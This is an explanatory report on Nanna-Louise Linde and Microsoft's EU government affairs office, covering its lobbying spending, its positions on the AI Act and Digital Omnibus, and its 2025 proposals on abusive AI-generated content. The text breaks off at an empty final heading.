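# Nanna-Louise Linde and Microsoft's government affairs work in Europe

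## Linde's career and the Microsoft office in Brussels

Nanna-Louise Wildfang Linde is a Danish competition lawyer and Microsoft's vice president for European Government Affairs. Government affairs means a company's dealings with governments and lawmakers, including lobbying. Linde took the post in September 2022, while the European Union was still negotiating the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, and has stayed in it through the law's adoption and into its first years of application. Her office argues Microsoft's case in Brussels on that law and many other matters, including competition and Europe's dependence on American cloud services.

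### From antitrust law to government affairs

Most public information about Linde's career comes from Microsoft or from Linde herself. The most detailed account is an interview from her first weeks in the job, Microsoft's *Protecting fundamental values and driving technological progress in the EU*. She began as a commercial attorney at a large Danish law firm, specialising in antitrust, the law against cartels and the abuse of market power. She lectured and published on the subject, which she says is how Microsoft noticed her. In 2005 she became the company's legal director for Denmark and Norway. In 2012 she was promoted to assistant general counsel, a senior in-house lawyer, leading the Western European North and Central team. That job included government relations, and she describes taking on this kind of external work as an important shift in her career.

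Her next post covered legal matters and government relations in 32 countries of Central and Eastern Europe. Fortune Greece's *Nanna-Louise Wildfang Linde*, a profile from that period, gives her title as associate general counsel and mentions 14 years of work with European governments. If those years are counted from 2005, she would have been working in the region by about 2019. Microsoft's *About this Blog* highlights two efforts from those years, a project to preserve Greek cultural heritage digitally and the company's support for the Ukrainian government, including on cybersecurity. Linde says she also worked with governments in the region on responsible AI.

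Linde had spent some 17 years at Microsoft when she took the Brussels job, while her predecessor, Casper Klynge, came from outside the company. Klynge was a career diplomat, and he recounts in *New crew, (almost) same mission* that he had worked for the Danish government, NATO and the EU. His last posting was to Silicon Valley, as the first ambassador of any country to the technology industry. Microsoft (2020) announced that he would take over in Brussels on 1 March 2020 and report to Brad Smith, the company's president. He still held the title on 28 June 2022, when he opened a Microsoft policy event (Microsoft, 2022), and he later joined the Danish Chamber of Commerce, according to the OECD's *Casper Klynge*. Klynge succeeded John Frank, who left to open Microsoft's office at the United Nations in New York. Frank's background was closer to Linde's. He was a lawyer who joined Microsoft in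 Paris in 1994, handled competition matters with the European Commission and led the Brussels team from November 2015, according to the United Nations' *John Frank*.

Linde very probably still holds the post at the end of 2026. Her speaker biography for the 2026 Copenhagen Democracy Summit, *Nanna-Louise Linde*, dates her tenure from September 2022, and the summit's *Trusted Tech* lists her as vice president on a panel of 12 May 2026. Microsoft's blog still named her as its European head in August. Other people signed the recent posts at the top of that blog in November, but Linde never posted often, so her absence is only weak evidence that she has left.

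Linde's signed posts suggest that competition law has remained a large part of her work. Microsoft's *Nanna-Louise Linde*, her author page on the policy blog, lists seven posts between October 2023 and June 2025. *Our commitment to cloud gaming in Europe* (Linde, 2023) discussed games streamed from remote servers and appeared eleven days after Microsoft completed its purchase of the game publisher Activision Blizzard. A month later, she and Rima Alaily, a deputy general counsel, wrote about changes to Windows under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that sets special duties for the largest platforms. In June 2025, she and Jenny Lay-Flurrie, the chief accessibility officer, wrote about the European Accessibility Act, which requires many products and services to work for people with disabilities. The longest-running matter was Teams, Microsoft's program for chat and video meetings. Slack,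 a rival, had complained in 2020 that Microsoft bundled Teams with its Office programs. On 31 August 2023, a month after the Commission opened a formal investigation, Linde announced changes to Microsoft 365 and Office 365 to meet European competition concerns. She presented further commitments in May 2025, and the Commission accepted a revised version and made it binding on 12 September 2025. Microsoft must offer its suites without Teams at a lower price and make it easier for rival programs to work with its software. Most of the commitments run for seven years. The Commission imposed no fine and did not find that Microsoft had broken the law.

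### How the EU makes laws, and what the office does about it

Three institutions make most EU laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, each settle on their own version. Negotiators from all three then meet behind closed doors, in a "trilogue", to agree on one text, which Parliament and the Council must both approve. A company that wants to change a law can therefore try while the Commission is drafting, in Parliament's committees, or through any national government in the Council. After a law is adopted, the company can still try to influence the Commission, which writes guidelines and, for many digital laws, enforces them.

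Microsoft's *Senior Director Public Policy* (2025), a job advertisement posted in December for a head of policy who would report to the holder of Linde's post, lists five teams in the office: policy, institutional relations, campaigns and partnerships, public affairs, and operations. The policy team's job is "monitoring, prioritizing, and ultimately influencing EU legislation" that may affect the company. Its members are mainly subject experts, who maintain contacts with officials, especially in the Commission, and warn the business side about upcoming policy changes.

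Microsoft's *Government Affairs Director* (2026), a job advertisement from July, describes a role for someone with long experience inside the EU institutions who can supply "political intelligence" on the Commission and the Council. The director would advise on building coalitions, spot political trends early and plan how to reach particular policymakers. The director would also help prepare senior executives for meetings with European politicians, with profiles of the people they will meet, suggested messages and advice on protocol. The duties also include strategies to "alleviate concerns about tech sovereignty". The advertised base pay is €131,000 to €220,900 a year.

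Microsoft's *Government Affairs Manager* (2026), a job advertisement posted in March, makes one manager responsible for preparing Vice President Linde's external meetings and events from start to finish, and for adapting talking points to different audiences. That is ordinary practice in a large company, but it is a reason to read her public statements as the office's positions at least as much as her private views. In another, undated advertisement, Microsoft calls the office the "Brussels Embassy" and describes it as becoming the centre that coordinates government affairs across Europe.

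Coalition building mostly means working through other organisations. According to the December advertisement, the head of policy is expected to help turn think tanks, academics, businesses and industry bodies into "advocates for Microsoft policy, political, and business priorities". Trade associations are the most visible channel because they speak for a whole industry. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), the European association of technology companies, announced Linde's election to its executive board on 1 June 2023, and DIGITALEUROPE (2024) still listed her on the board a year later, alongside representatives of Google, Cisco, SAP and Siemens. Quang-Minh Lepescheux, one of the office's directors, handles relations with the Parliament, the Council and the governments that take turns chairing the Council. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Lepescheux Quang-Minh*, he has also chaired the European Parliament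 task force of the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU since November 2023.

### Money, staff and the Transparency Register

Organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their staff, spending and interests in a public database, the Transparency Register. They fill in their own entries, give spending as a range rather than an exact sum, and update the figures at least once a year. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, run a website that copies the register daily and so preserves old entries.

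One of these, dated 22 October 2024 and kept on LobbyFacts' *Microsoft Corporation* page, shows lobbying costs of between €7,000,000 and €7,999,999 for July 2023 to June 2024. Microsoft declared 15 lobbyists, 13 spending half their working time on lobbying and two spending a tenth, equivalent to 6.7 full-time posts. Seven people held passes to the European Parliament. Linde was not one of them, and she does not appear in the site's list of pass holders, which goes back to 2012. The company also reported paying five outside firms a combined €1.3 to €1.8 million, with the largest share going to the public relations firm Burson Cohn & Wolfe. It listed nearly fifty memberships, partnerships and sponsorships, including the think tanks Bruegel and CEPS.

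These numbers are hard to interpret without Microsoft's notes on how it counts. The company says it took "a broad view" of spending. Its total covers staff in and outside Brussels so far as they deal with the EU institutions, answers to Commission consultations, white papers, blogs, media work, conferences and sponsorships, plus fees to consultancies, law firms and trade associations for advocacy. It counts people more narrowly, leaving out executives, occasional experts and other employees who spend only a minimal share of their time on lobbying, and the resulting figure of 6.7 full-time posts is not the size of Linde's office. The two figures therefore measure different things. Dividing the spending by the number of posts gives more than €1 million per post, several times the top salary in the July advertisement, so the pay of the declared lobbyists is probably a minor part of the total.

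LobbyFacts lists 221 "high-level" meetings between Microsoft and the Commission since December 2014, but warns that some appear twice. A conversation with the climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, at Davos in January 2024 appears to be one such duplicate. Until the end of 2024 the list covered only meetings with commissioners, their personal staff and directors-general, the top civil servants. Since January 2025 it has also included lower-ranking managers, so the total mixes two definitions. It excludes contacts with more junior officials, the Parliament and national governments. The list names the officials present but usually not the lobbyists. An entry of 7 February 2023 records a member of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's staff "Meeting new VP for European Affairs on digital topics". That fits Linde's arrival, but the entry gives no name.

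LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), written with Corporate Europe Observatory, puts Microsoft's declared lobbying spending at €7 million, 40% more than in 2020. The report uses the bottom of each declared band, so this figure is consistent with no change since the 2024 entry. Meta declared at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million and Apple €8 million. The 23 biggest technology lobbies, each declaring €1 million or more, spent a total of €73 million, up 57.8% since 2020. Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Euronews, October 2025) gives a larger figure from the same two groups, €151 million a year, but it covers the whole technology industry, so the two totals do not show a fall.

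The register's data may be unreliable. LobbyControl complains that the register is voluntary, that nobody can fine an organisation for a false entry, and that its secretariat has too few staff to check the data. The report's examples of doubtful entries include the airline KLM, which declared a Brussels office and three full-time lobbyists on a budget of under €200,000. Microsoft is not among the examples. After the campaigners complained in 2025, the secretariat concluded that nine corporate lobbies had substantially under-reported their spending, and Nestlé alone added €850,000 to its declared figure.

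The same complaint led to corrections worth €47.7 million in all, but only €2.45 million of that was additions. The rest was spending that organisations had overstated, or entries that disappeared from the register. This is decent evidence that the data are poor, but weaker evidence for the campaigners' larger suspicion that companies systematically declare too little, although a complaint can only correct errors that somebody has spotted. Microsoft's €7 million is most safely read as what the company says it spends, under a fairly wide definition that it applies itself.

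### The AI Act in outline

Artificial intelligence is the first item on the list of EU files that Microsoft declares it lobbies on. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. It sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans the most harmful practices, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse for it in unrelated settings. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can have a loan, remain legal but need risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and a check that they comply with the rules before they go on sale. Some other systems only have to meet transparency rules. For example, a chatbot's users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. Most remaining uses,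 such as spam filters, face hardly any new obligations.

The tiers work for systems with a definite purpose but fit less well with general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, because developers cannot know every way others will use them. The Act therefore has separate rules for these models, mainly on documentation and copyright, with further duties on safety testing and security for the most powerful ones.

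A company's obligations also depend on whether it is a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. If a bank buys software to judge loan applications, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The provider has most of the obligations for a high-risk system, but the deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor its performance. Microsoft can be either. It sells AI systems such as its Copilot assistants, uses AI in its own business, and supplies other companies' models through its cloud to customers who build products on them. A customer that does so may become a provider itself, and it then needs information about the model that only the model's developer has.

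## Microsoft and the EU AI Act, 2022 to 2026

Linde took over the Brussels office about halfway through the making of the AI Act. The Commission had proposed the law on 21 April 2021, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the Council's position to 6 December 2022, three months after she arrived. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. The Council and Parliament reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its first bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. In November 2025, before the rules for high-risk systems took effect, the Commission proposed to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital laws. The amendments to the Act became law in July 2026.

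### Linde's remarks on AI rules

Linde has said little in public about the Act itself. In the interview that Microsoft published in October 2022, she said that people "will not fully avail themselves of technology they don't trust", and that trust requires regulation with guardrails to protect people's rights and keep markets open. She also said that the speed of technological change makes it hard to write laws that are both effective and "future proofed". She gave AI as an example, saying that it is simple to call for AI to be inclusive, accountable, reliable and fair but harder to achieve this, and that officials, companies, NGOs and academics should all have a voice. She did not mention the AI Act, which was then before the Council and Parliament.

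Her other general statement came on 1 February 2024, eight weeks after the political agreement on the Act. Microsoft published her excerpt from a company paper, "Ideas for Europe for the Next Five Years", written for the European election year. One of its five themes is "leading in responsible AI". Linde writes that Microsoft wants to make AI widely available and ensure it is safe, secure and accountable to the European public. She does not discuss any of the Act's provisions.

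None of the seven posts on her Microsoft author page is about the Act, though two concern deepfakes. She may have said more in her panel appearances or in the Danish press, but her known remarks on AI regulation in general are no more detailed than this.

Other executives argued the company's case publicly. Digital Watch's *Microsoft's support for the EU AI Act* summarises a blog post by Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, that backs the Act and sets out a five-point plan for governing AI. The plan includes "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure, and a legal framework based on how AI technology is built. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote the main post on complying with the Act.

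### Who should answer for a general-purpose model

The longest argument over the Act was about whether its duties should fall on the company that makes a general-purpose model or on whoever applies it. Suppose a bank rents a language model through Microsoft's cloud, adds its own instructions and records of past loans, and builds a tool that reads applications and recommends which to refuse. An employee later notices that the tool recommends refusal more often for applicants with foreign-sounding names than for other applicants with the same income and debts. The cause could be the model's training data, the bank's past lending decisions or the bank's instructions. The bank can't see the training data, and the model's developer, which knows that data, probably doesn't know that anyone is using the model to judge loans.

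Microsoft had set out its position on who should be accountable in about October 2021, before Linde took up her role. Its example was a restaurant that uses a text analysis service to find praise in customer reviews, which is harmless, and then uses the same service to scan job applicants' CVs, which could affect their rights. The supplier often cannot tell which way the service is being used, so Microsoft wanted the law to assign accountability "to those closest to the potentially impacted citizens". It accepted that suppliers should test their systems, explain them and develop them responsibly. It also asked for a separate role of "deployer". The final Act uses that word, although the Commission's proposal had already put some duties on "users".

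*Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes a 2022 letter in which Microsoft and its co-signatories argued that the Act needed no specific section on general-purpose AI, because developers cannot anticipate everything that others will build. The Software Alliance (BSA), a lobby group that Microsoft founded, wanted the duties to fall on whoever uses the AI for a high-risk purpose.

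More than 50 institutions and experts argued the opposite in an open letter in April 2023. They reasoned that only the developers know how they trained their models and can change them, so a law that exempted the developers would leave smaller companies responsible for faults they could not find or fix. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, who signed the letter, told Perrigo that an exemption would protect the companies "at the heart of the AI industry" from scrutiny.

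Both arguments apply to the bank. A developer cannot reasonably test a model for fairness in lending, hiring, medicine and every other use before selling it, and a bank cannot inspect or retrain the model it rents. These limits are a good reason to divide the duties between the two companies, but not to exempt either.

The adopted Act divides duties between the bank and the model's developer. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Because the bank built the tool and uses it under its own name, it is both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system and has the high-risk duties of both roles. The model's developer must document the model and give the bank enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. If the model is among the most powerful, the developer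 must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning harms on a very large scale. Nobody has to show that the model is fair for lending before the bank adopts it. This division is close to the one Microsoft wanted. Microsoft's own duties depend on who developed the model. If another company did, that company generally has the developer's duties, even though the model runs on Microsoft's cloud.

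### Microsoft's requests in the 2023 negotiations

This outcome was far from certain in early 2023. ChatGPT had come out a few months before, and in March the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act proposed classing systems like it as high-risk. By June, Parliament had dropped that idea and instead proposed duties for "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models. Their developers would have to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of models that generate content would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

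Microsoft sent position papers to national governments during the trilogue. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers from the Swedish government under freedom-of-information law and described them in *Byte by byte*, written during the talks. Microsoft preferred Parliament's "more targeted approach" to the Council's, which it thought would treat many low-risk models as high-risk. The table compares the changes Microsoft requested, as the campaigners report them, with the law that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024.

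| Microsoft's request in 2023 | The adopted Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove references to independent experts | Developers of the most powerful models must test them, but may do so themselves | Largely granted |
| Remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Developers must publish a summary of all content used in training and have a copyright policy | Refused |
| Limit transparency duties to "image, audio and video" | The duties also cover machine-generated text, and chatbot users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine | Refused |
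| Exempt models that are not on the market | Research and development before a model goes on the market is exempt | Largely granted |
| Refer to "energy efficiency" instead of "environmental impact" | Developers must document energy consumption, but not wider environmental effects | Largely granted |
| Cover only the most capable models (October 2023) | Safety duties apply only to the most capable models, but documentation and copyright duties reach much further | Partly granted |
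| Let companies that judge a system not to be high-risk keep that assessment and show it on request | They may do so, but must also register the system in an EU database | Partly granted |

In its October request, Microsoft accepted some rules for models, a retreat from the 2022 letter. The two requests that were clearly refused were its most concrete. The final copyright duty is even wider than Parliament's draft, because the summary must cover all training content and not only protected works. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the marking rules cover synthetic text.

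Corporate Europe Observatory objected that Microsoft was trying to avoid outside checks and shift compliance work to the companies that use its models. It also pointed out that transparency rules limited to images, sound and video would not have covered chatbots' written answers. Microsoft called the copyright duty "disproportionate and burdensome".

The campaigners have the stronger argument on copyright. Microsoft argued generally that duties should fall on whoever knows how a system is used, but a summary of training data has nothing to do with use, and only the developer can write it. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of outside testing. Microsoft may have had good practical reasons for both requests, such as cost or trade secrets, but the requests needed a separate defence, and the short phrases that the campaigners quote do not include one.

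Corporate Europe Observatory also concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. Microsoft's updated paper, which asks for rules on only "the most capable category of models", is dated 13 October 2023, four days before the press reported that negotiators were discussing a special tier for such models. The group may be right, and a leak would not be unusual in Brussels, but Microsoft's wording does not prove one. The group's article also quotes Google asking in early September for rules on "only the most capable foundation models", so the idea was already circulating.

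Even where Microsoft got what it wanted, others had asked for much the same thing. The US government suggested in August 2023 that outside experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy reportedly resisted any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over it. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) itself concludes that two European start-ups, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, "tipped the scales" through their access to the French and German governments.

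The same article cites a report by the journalist Luca Bertuzzi that people involved in the talks had noticed Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the work for them. In February 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Green members of Parliament then asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The timing makes that a fair question, but the article gives no evidence that the companies had any agreement during the negotiations.

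### What the Commission's meeting list can show

Besides the entry of 7 February 2023 that seems to refer to Linde, LobbyFacts lists several meetings on AI between Microsoft and the Commission that year. On 2 March, Werner Stengg, an adviser to Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager, met Microsoft about the "Artificial Intelligence act". On 28 April, Vestager and three of her staff discussed "large language models and search" with the company. Later that year, Microsoft had three more meetings whose listed subjects include AI, two with the staff of the justice commissioner and one with the budget commissioner.

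None of these entries includes what anyone said or the name of anyone from Microsoft. Only the 2 March entry mentions the Act. The April meeting may have had little to do with the Act, because Vestager was also in charge of competition and Microsoft had recently added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained minutes of a March 2023 meeting between the Commission and Microsoft, at which the company asked for rules on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". The minutes are good evidence of what Microsoft wanted, but the company had already published that position.

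Showing influence would require knowing what the officials thought beforehand, whether they changed their minds, and whether their view then prevailed. The third is especially hard to establish here because Parliament and the Council made the final decision, and the list omits the company's contacts with both.

The campaigners counted 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament declared in 2023, up to mid-October. Companies and trade associations accounted for 185 of them. Microsoft was among the three organisations with the most meetings, and had four in March alone. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, told the campaigners that people from Microsoft's ethics team had argued to her that month for voluntary rather than mandatory commitments. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society groups. This imbalance is a reasonable cause for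 concern, because officials who hear from one side far more often may come to see its problems as the important ones. However, the imbalance cannot explain why Microsoft lost on copyright and text.

### Complying with the Act

The division of duties remained a problem for Microsoft after the law was in place. On 15 January 2025, two weeks before the first bans took effect, the company asked the EU to clarify how far developers must go to stop their customers from breaking the rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Asking EU for Clarity on AI Developer Responsibility* (2025). For example, the Act prohibits emotion recognition in most workplaces, and an employer could try to build such a system from general services on Microsoft's cloud. Fines for prohibited uses can reach 7% of a company's worldwide revenue.

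In *Innovating in line with the European Union's AI Act*, a Microsoft post of 22 January that refers readers to Crampton's, Kakar (2025) says that the company is building its products to meet its obligations under the Act and helping customers to meet theirs. Microsoft's *Innovate with AI while complying with the EU AI Act*, an undated compliance page, says that the company has added the Act's prohibited practices to an internal policy that employees must consult before they develop or deploy an AI system, and has changed its contracts to prevent improper use by customers. These are Microsoft's own descriptions, and they do not show how well the procedures work.

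For general-purpose models, the main tool is a voluntary code of practice, which 13 independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters: transparency and copyright, which are for all developers of such models, and safety and security, which is only for developers of the most advanced ones. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. Those that do not sign it have the same legal duties and must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

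Smith was cautious at first. "I think it's likely we will sign. We need to read the documents," he said on 18 July, as quoted in The Star's *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). He welcomed direct engagement with industry by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Two weeks later Microsoft was among the first 26 signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). It signed all three chapters, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign.

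Microsoft thus signed a code that covers two matters it had resisted in 2023. The copyright chapter sets out how to meet a duty that is now law. Under the safety chapter, which goes beyond the Act, developers of the most advanced models should bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Signing is weak evidence that Microsoft had changed its mind, because it was probably the easiest way to comply and most of its large competitors also signed.

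### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed its amendments to the AI Act on 19 November 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, attributes the proposal mainly to two delays. Governments had been slow to designate the authorities that would enforce the Act, and the technical standards that companies need to comply with the high-risk rules were late. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

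Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for AI systems used in high-risk areas such as recruitment or credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that much of the rest of the Act went ahead. Most transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, when authorities also gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. A new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December 2026. Generative systems that were on the market before August have until the same date to start marking their output.

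For the bank with the loan-screening tool, the high-risk duties therefore begin in December 2027 instead of August 2026. When the Commission made its proposals, Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan "without their knowledge or consent" (Euronews, 2025). He was criticising the whole Omnibus, which also included proposals on data protection. The law adopted in July changes the AI Act but not the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, so the bank's customers keep their existing GDPR rights in the meantime.

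Under another change, the AI Office supervises an AI system when the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. This would cover an assistant that Microsoft built on its own model. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including financial institutions, according to the Council's press release, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) republished as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

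Microsoft's own published position on the Omnibus does not address whether to delay the AI Act's deadlines. Microsoft (2026), a paper of 30 January filed in the German parliament's lobby register, deals with data protection and online privacy. It welcomes the package and supports the proposal to recognise "legitimate interests" as a legal ground for developing AI with personal data, so that companies would not have to ask for consent. It also argues that developers sometimes cannot avoid exposure to sensitive data, such as health information, and asks for flexible safeguards.

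The clearest demands for delay came from organisations other than Microsoft. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) quotes Meta asking for a pause in the Act, but quotes Microsoft only on data protection and cookies. DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association on whose board Linde sat in 2023 and 2024, wanted the high-risk rules to wait until at least 12 months after the relevant standards were published. BSA (2026) welcomed the Commission's plans and asked for better transitional periods. Business and Human Rights Centre's *Microsoft did not respond* records that the company did not accept an invitation to respond to the campaigners' analysis.

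Microsoft was probably content with the delay, given what its trade associations asked for, but an association's paper is weaker evidence than a statement from the company because it is a compromise among many members. The associations also did not get everything they wanted. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates that do not depend on when the standards are ready. They also restored companies' duty to register systems they have judged not to be high-risk, which the Commission had proposed to delete and DIGITALEUROPE wanted to abolish.

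## The 2025 proposals on deepfakes and other abusive AI content

Linde's most detailed public work on AI concerns deepfakes, which are images, video or audio that AI has made or altered to imitate a real person. She first wrote about them on 23 May 2024, two weeks before the European Parliament elections, in Microsoft's *Addressing the deepfake challenge ahead of the European elections* (2024). She conceded that deepfakes had not yet had a meaningful effect on any election, but wanted parties and voters to be ready. Most of the post describes Microsoft's own work. The company had briefed candidates and party staff in Brussels and all 27 member states, offered campaigns and news organisations a tool for recording where their pictures and videos came from, and started an awareness campaign called "Check. Recheck. Vote." It had also joined 26 other technology companies in an accord against deceptive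 AI content in elections. Linde asked political parties not to make or spread such content, but did not ask for new laws.

Microsoft published its proposals on 20 March 2025 in a white paper, *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content across the EU*. Linde wrote the foreword and signed the covering letter, Microsoft's *Letter to the European Commission and European Parliament on Protecting the Public* (2025), which was addressed to four commissioners, Parliament's president and its members. Microsoft consulted five organisations on the paper: the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to get child abuse images removed from the internet; the WeProtect Global Alliance; Women Political Leaders; the European Seniors' Union; and menABLE, an EU-funded youth project. Microsoft lists the heads of the first four below Linde's signature as people it consulted. The paper names Linde as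 the author of the foreword and names no other author.

By then Microsoft was focusing less on elections. It accepted that there was little evidence that AI disinformation had affected the 2024 European elections, and aimed most of its recommendations at protecting children, women and older adults.

### What Microsoft asked for

To protect children, Microsoft's main request was for the EU to adopt a revised version, or "recast", of its 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. A directive requires national governments to write its rules into their own law. Most member states had already made AI-generated abuse material a crime, but their definitions differed. The recast would set a common definition that includes realistic artificial images. Microsoft also wanted an expert taskforce on AI-enabled abuse and a yearly policy dialogue with young people.

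Microsoft also asked for an extension of a temporary exemption from the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law on confidential communications. The exemption let messaging services voluntarily scan private messages for abuse material, and it was due to expire in April 2026. Microsoft wanted a permanent legal basis to follow the extension. Its own detection tool, PhotoDNA, calculates a numerical fingerprint of a picture and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. This method can't recognise newly generated images, so Microsoft wanted the permanent law to allow newer technology too. That is a big step, because software that looks for unknown images has to judge what is in people's private messages and will sometimes be wrong.

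To protect women, Microsoft concentrated on the EU's 2024 directive on violence against women, which governments have until June 2027 to write into national law. The directive makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Microsoft pointed out that the wording refers to a person "engaged in a sexually explicit activity", which might not cover a fake picture of a woman who is simply naked, the kind that "nudifier" apps make from ordinary photographs. Microsoft therefore asked governments to mention nudity explicitly in their laws.

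Microsoft's main proposal for older adults was a clear legal basis, with safeguards, for processing personal data to detect fraud. Detecting fraud requires looking for patterns in many people's messages, calls or account activity. The GDPR already recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but Microsoft complained that some authorities interpret it too conservatively and that only some countries, such as Finland, allow enough processing under the ePrivacy Directive. The change would apply to everyone's data, so presenting it as a measure for older people is rather misleading. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the change, because it sells phone networks a service that analyses calls in real time for signs of a scam. The proposal may still be good, but lawmakers should judge it as a general change to privacy law.

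The remaining recommendations were to educate the public about AI and to ban the removal of provenance metadata, which is attached to a file and records where the file came from and whether AI made or changed it.

### How provenance metadata and watermarks work

Microsoft co-founded the coalition behind the main standard for provenance metadata, C2PA, in 2021. Suppose a scammer uses an AI image generator to make a picture of a famous actor in hospital. Scammers did this to a French woman, who believed she was helping Brad Pitt and lost hundreds of thousands of euros. A generator that follows the standard does three things:

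1. It writes a short record of how the picture was made, including the fact that AI made it.
2. It calculates a hash, a short string of characters derived from the image data. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret key and stores them in the file.

Another program can then recalculate the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody has altered the picture or the record, the check fails.

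The signature makes the record hard to forge but does not stop people from removing it. A screenshot saves the pixels to a new file without the record. Many websites also resize or compress uploaded pictures and save the result as a new file, often without the metadata. Even if a site copied the old record across, the hash would no longer match, because the pixels would have changed. The victim would then receive a picture with no valid record. Most genuine pictures on her phone would have none either, so she could not use its absence to tell whether the picture was fake.

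A generator watermarks a picture by slightly changing many pixels in a pattern that people cannot see but a matching detector can find. According to Mondaq's summary of the first draft of an EU code on marking AI content, such marks are intended to survive compression, resizing and changes of format. They can often survive a screenshot, because it copies the pixels. Heavy editing or a deliberate attack may still destroy them, and a scammer can avoid them by using a generator that doesn't add any.

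Microsoft proposed that governments make it a crime to intentionally and deceptively remove provenance metadata from AI content, much as it is illegal to tamper with a car's identification number. People could still delete personal details from the metadata, and the law would protect journalists, whistleblowers and researchers.

The proposed ban on removing labels does not fit its purpose very well. Microsoft thought it particularly important for large platforms, because labels are useless if the sites that spread the content strip them out. But a platform that drops metadata when it compresses a picture is not trying to deceive anyone, so the offence would probably not apply. It would apply to scammers, but they are already committing fraud, and prosecutors would have to prove that the picture once had the metadata. A duty on platforms to keep the metadata would be more useful. Labels also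 do little for a woman in a fake nude picture, which can humiliate her even when everyone knows it is fake.

### The evidence in the white paper

According to the paper, an estimated 42.5% of detected fraud attempts used AI. Microsoft attributes the figure to a 2024 study by the polling company Censuswide, cited through a financial technology news site, and gives it in a passage about identity fraud at European financial institutions. The figure doesn't measure money lost or the ages of the victims. It suggests that financial institutions see a lot of AI-assisted fraud. Linde's letter uses it as evidence about older people, but it hardly supports conclusions about them.

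The letter also describes the 42.5% as "a 2,137% increase in the last three years". In the white paper, that increase applies to the 6.5% of fraud attempts that use deepfakes. The letter seems to have merged the two findings, which makes the growth of AI fraud in general look better documented than it is.

Both documents state that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99% of those depicted women. The white paper credits the 96% figure to Deeptrace in one place and Sensity AI in another, but both references lead to the same 2019 report. That report was over five years old when Microsoft used it and predates the current generation of image tools. It is good evidence that sexual images of women were the main use of deepfakes from early on, but it doesn't measure how many people make them now.

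The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports related to synthetic child abuse material in 2023, about 0.013% of its 36 million reports. Microsoft acknowledges that this is a small fraction. The letter adds that in one month of 2024 the Internet Watch Foundation found more than 3,000 AI-generated abuse images on the dark web, 90% of them realistic enough to fall under the same laws as real ones. Neither figure establishes a trend, but the second supports the request for a common legal definition because it shows that realistic artificial images already exist in large numbers.

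### Responsibility for the tools

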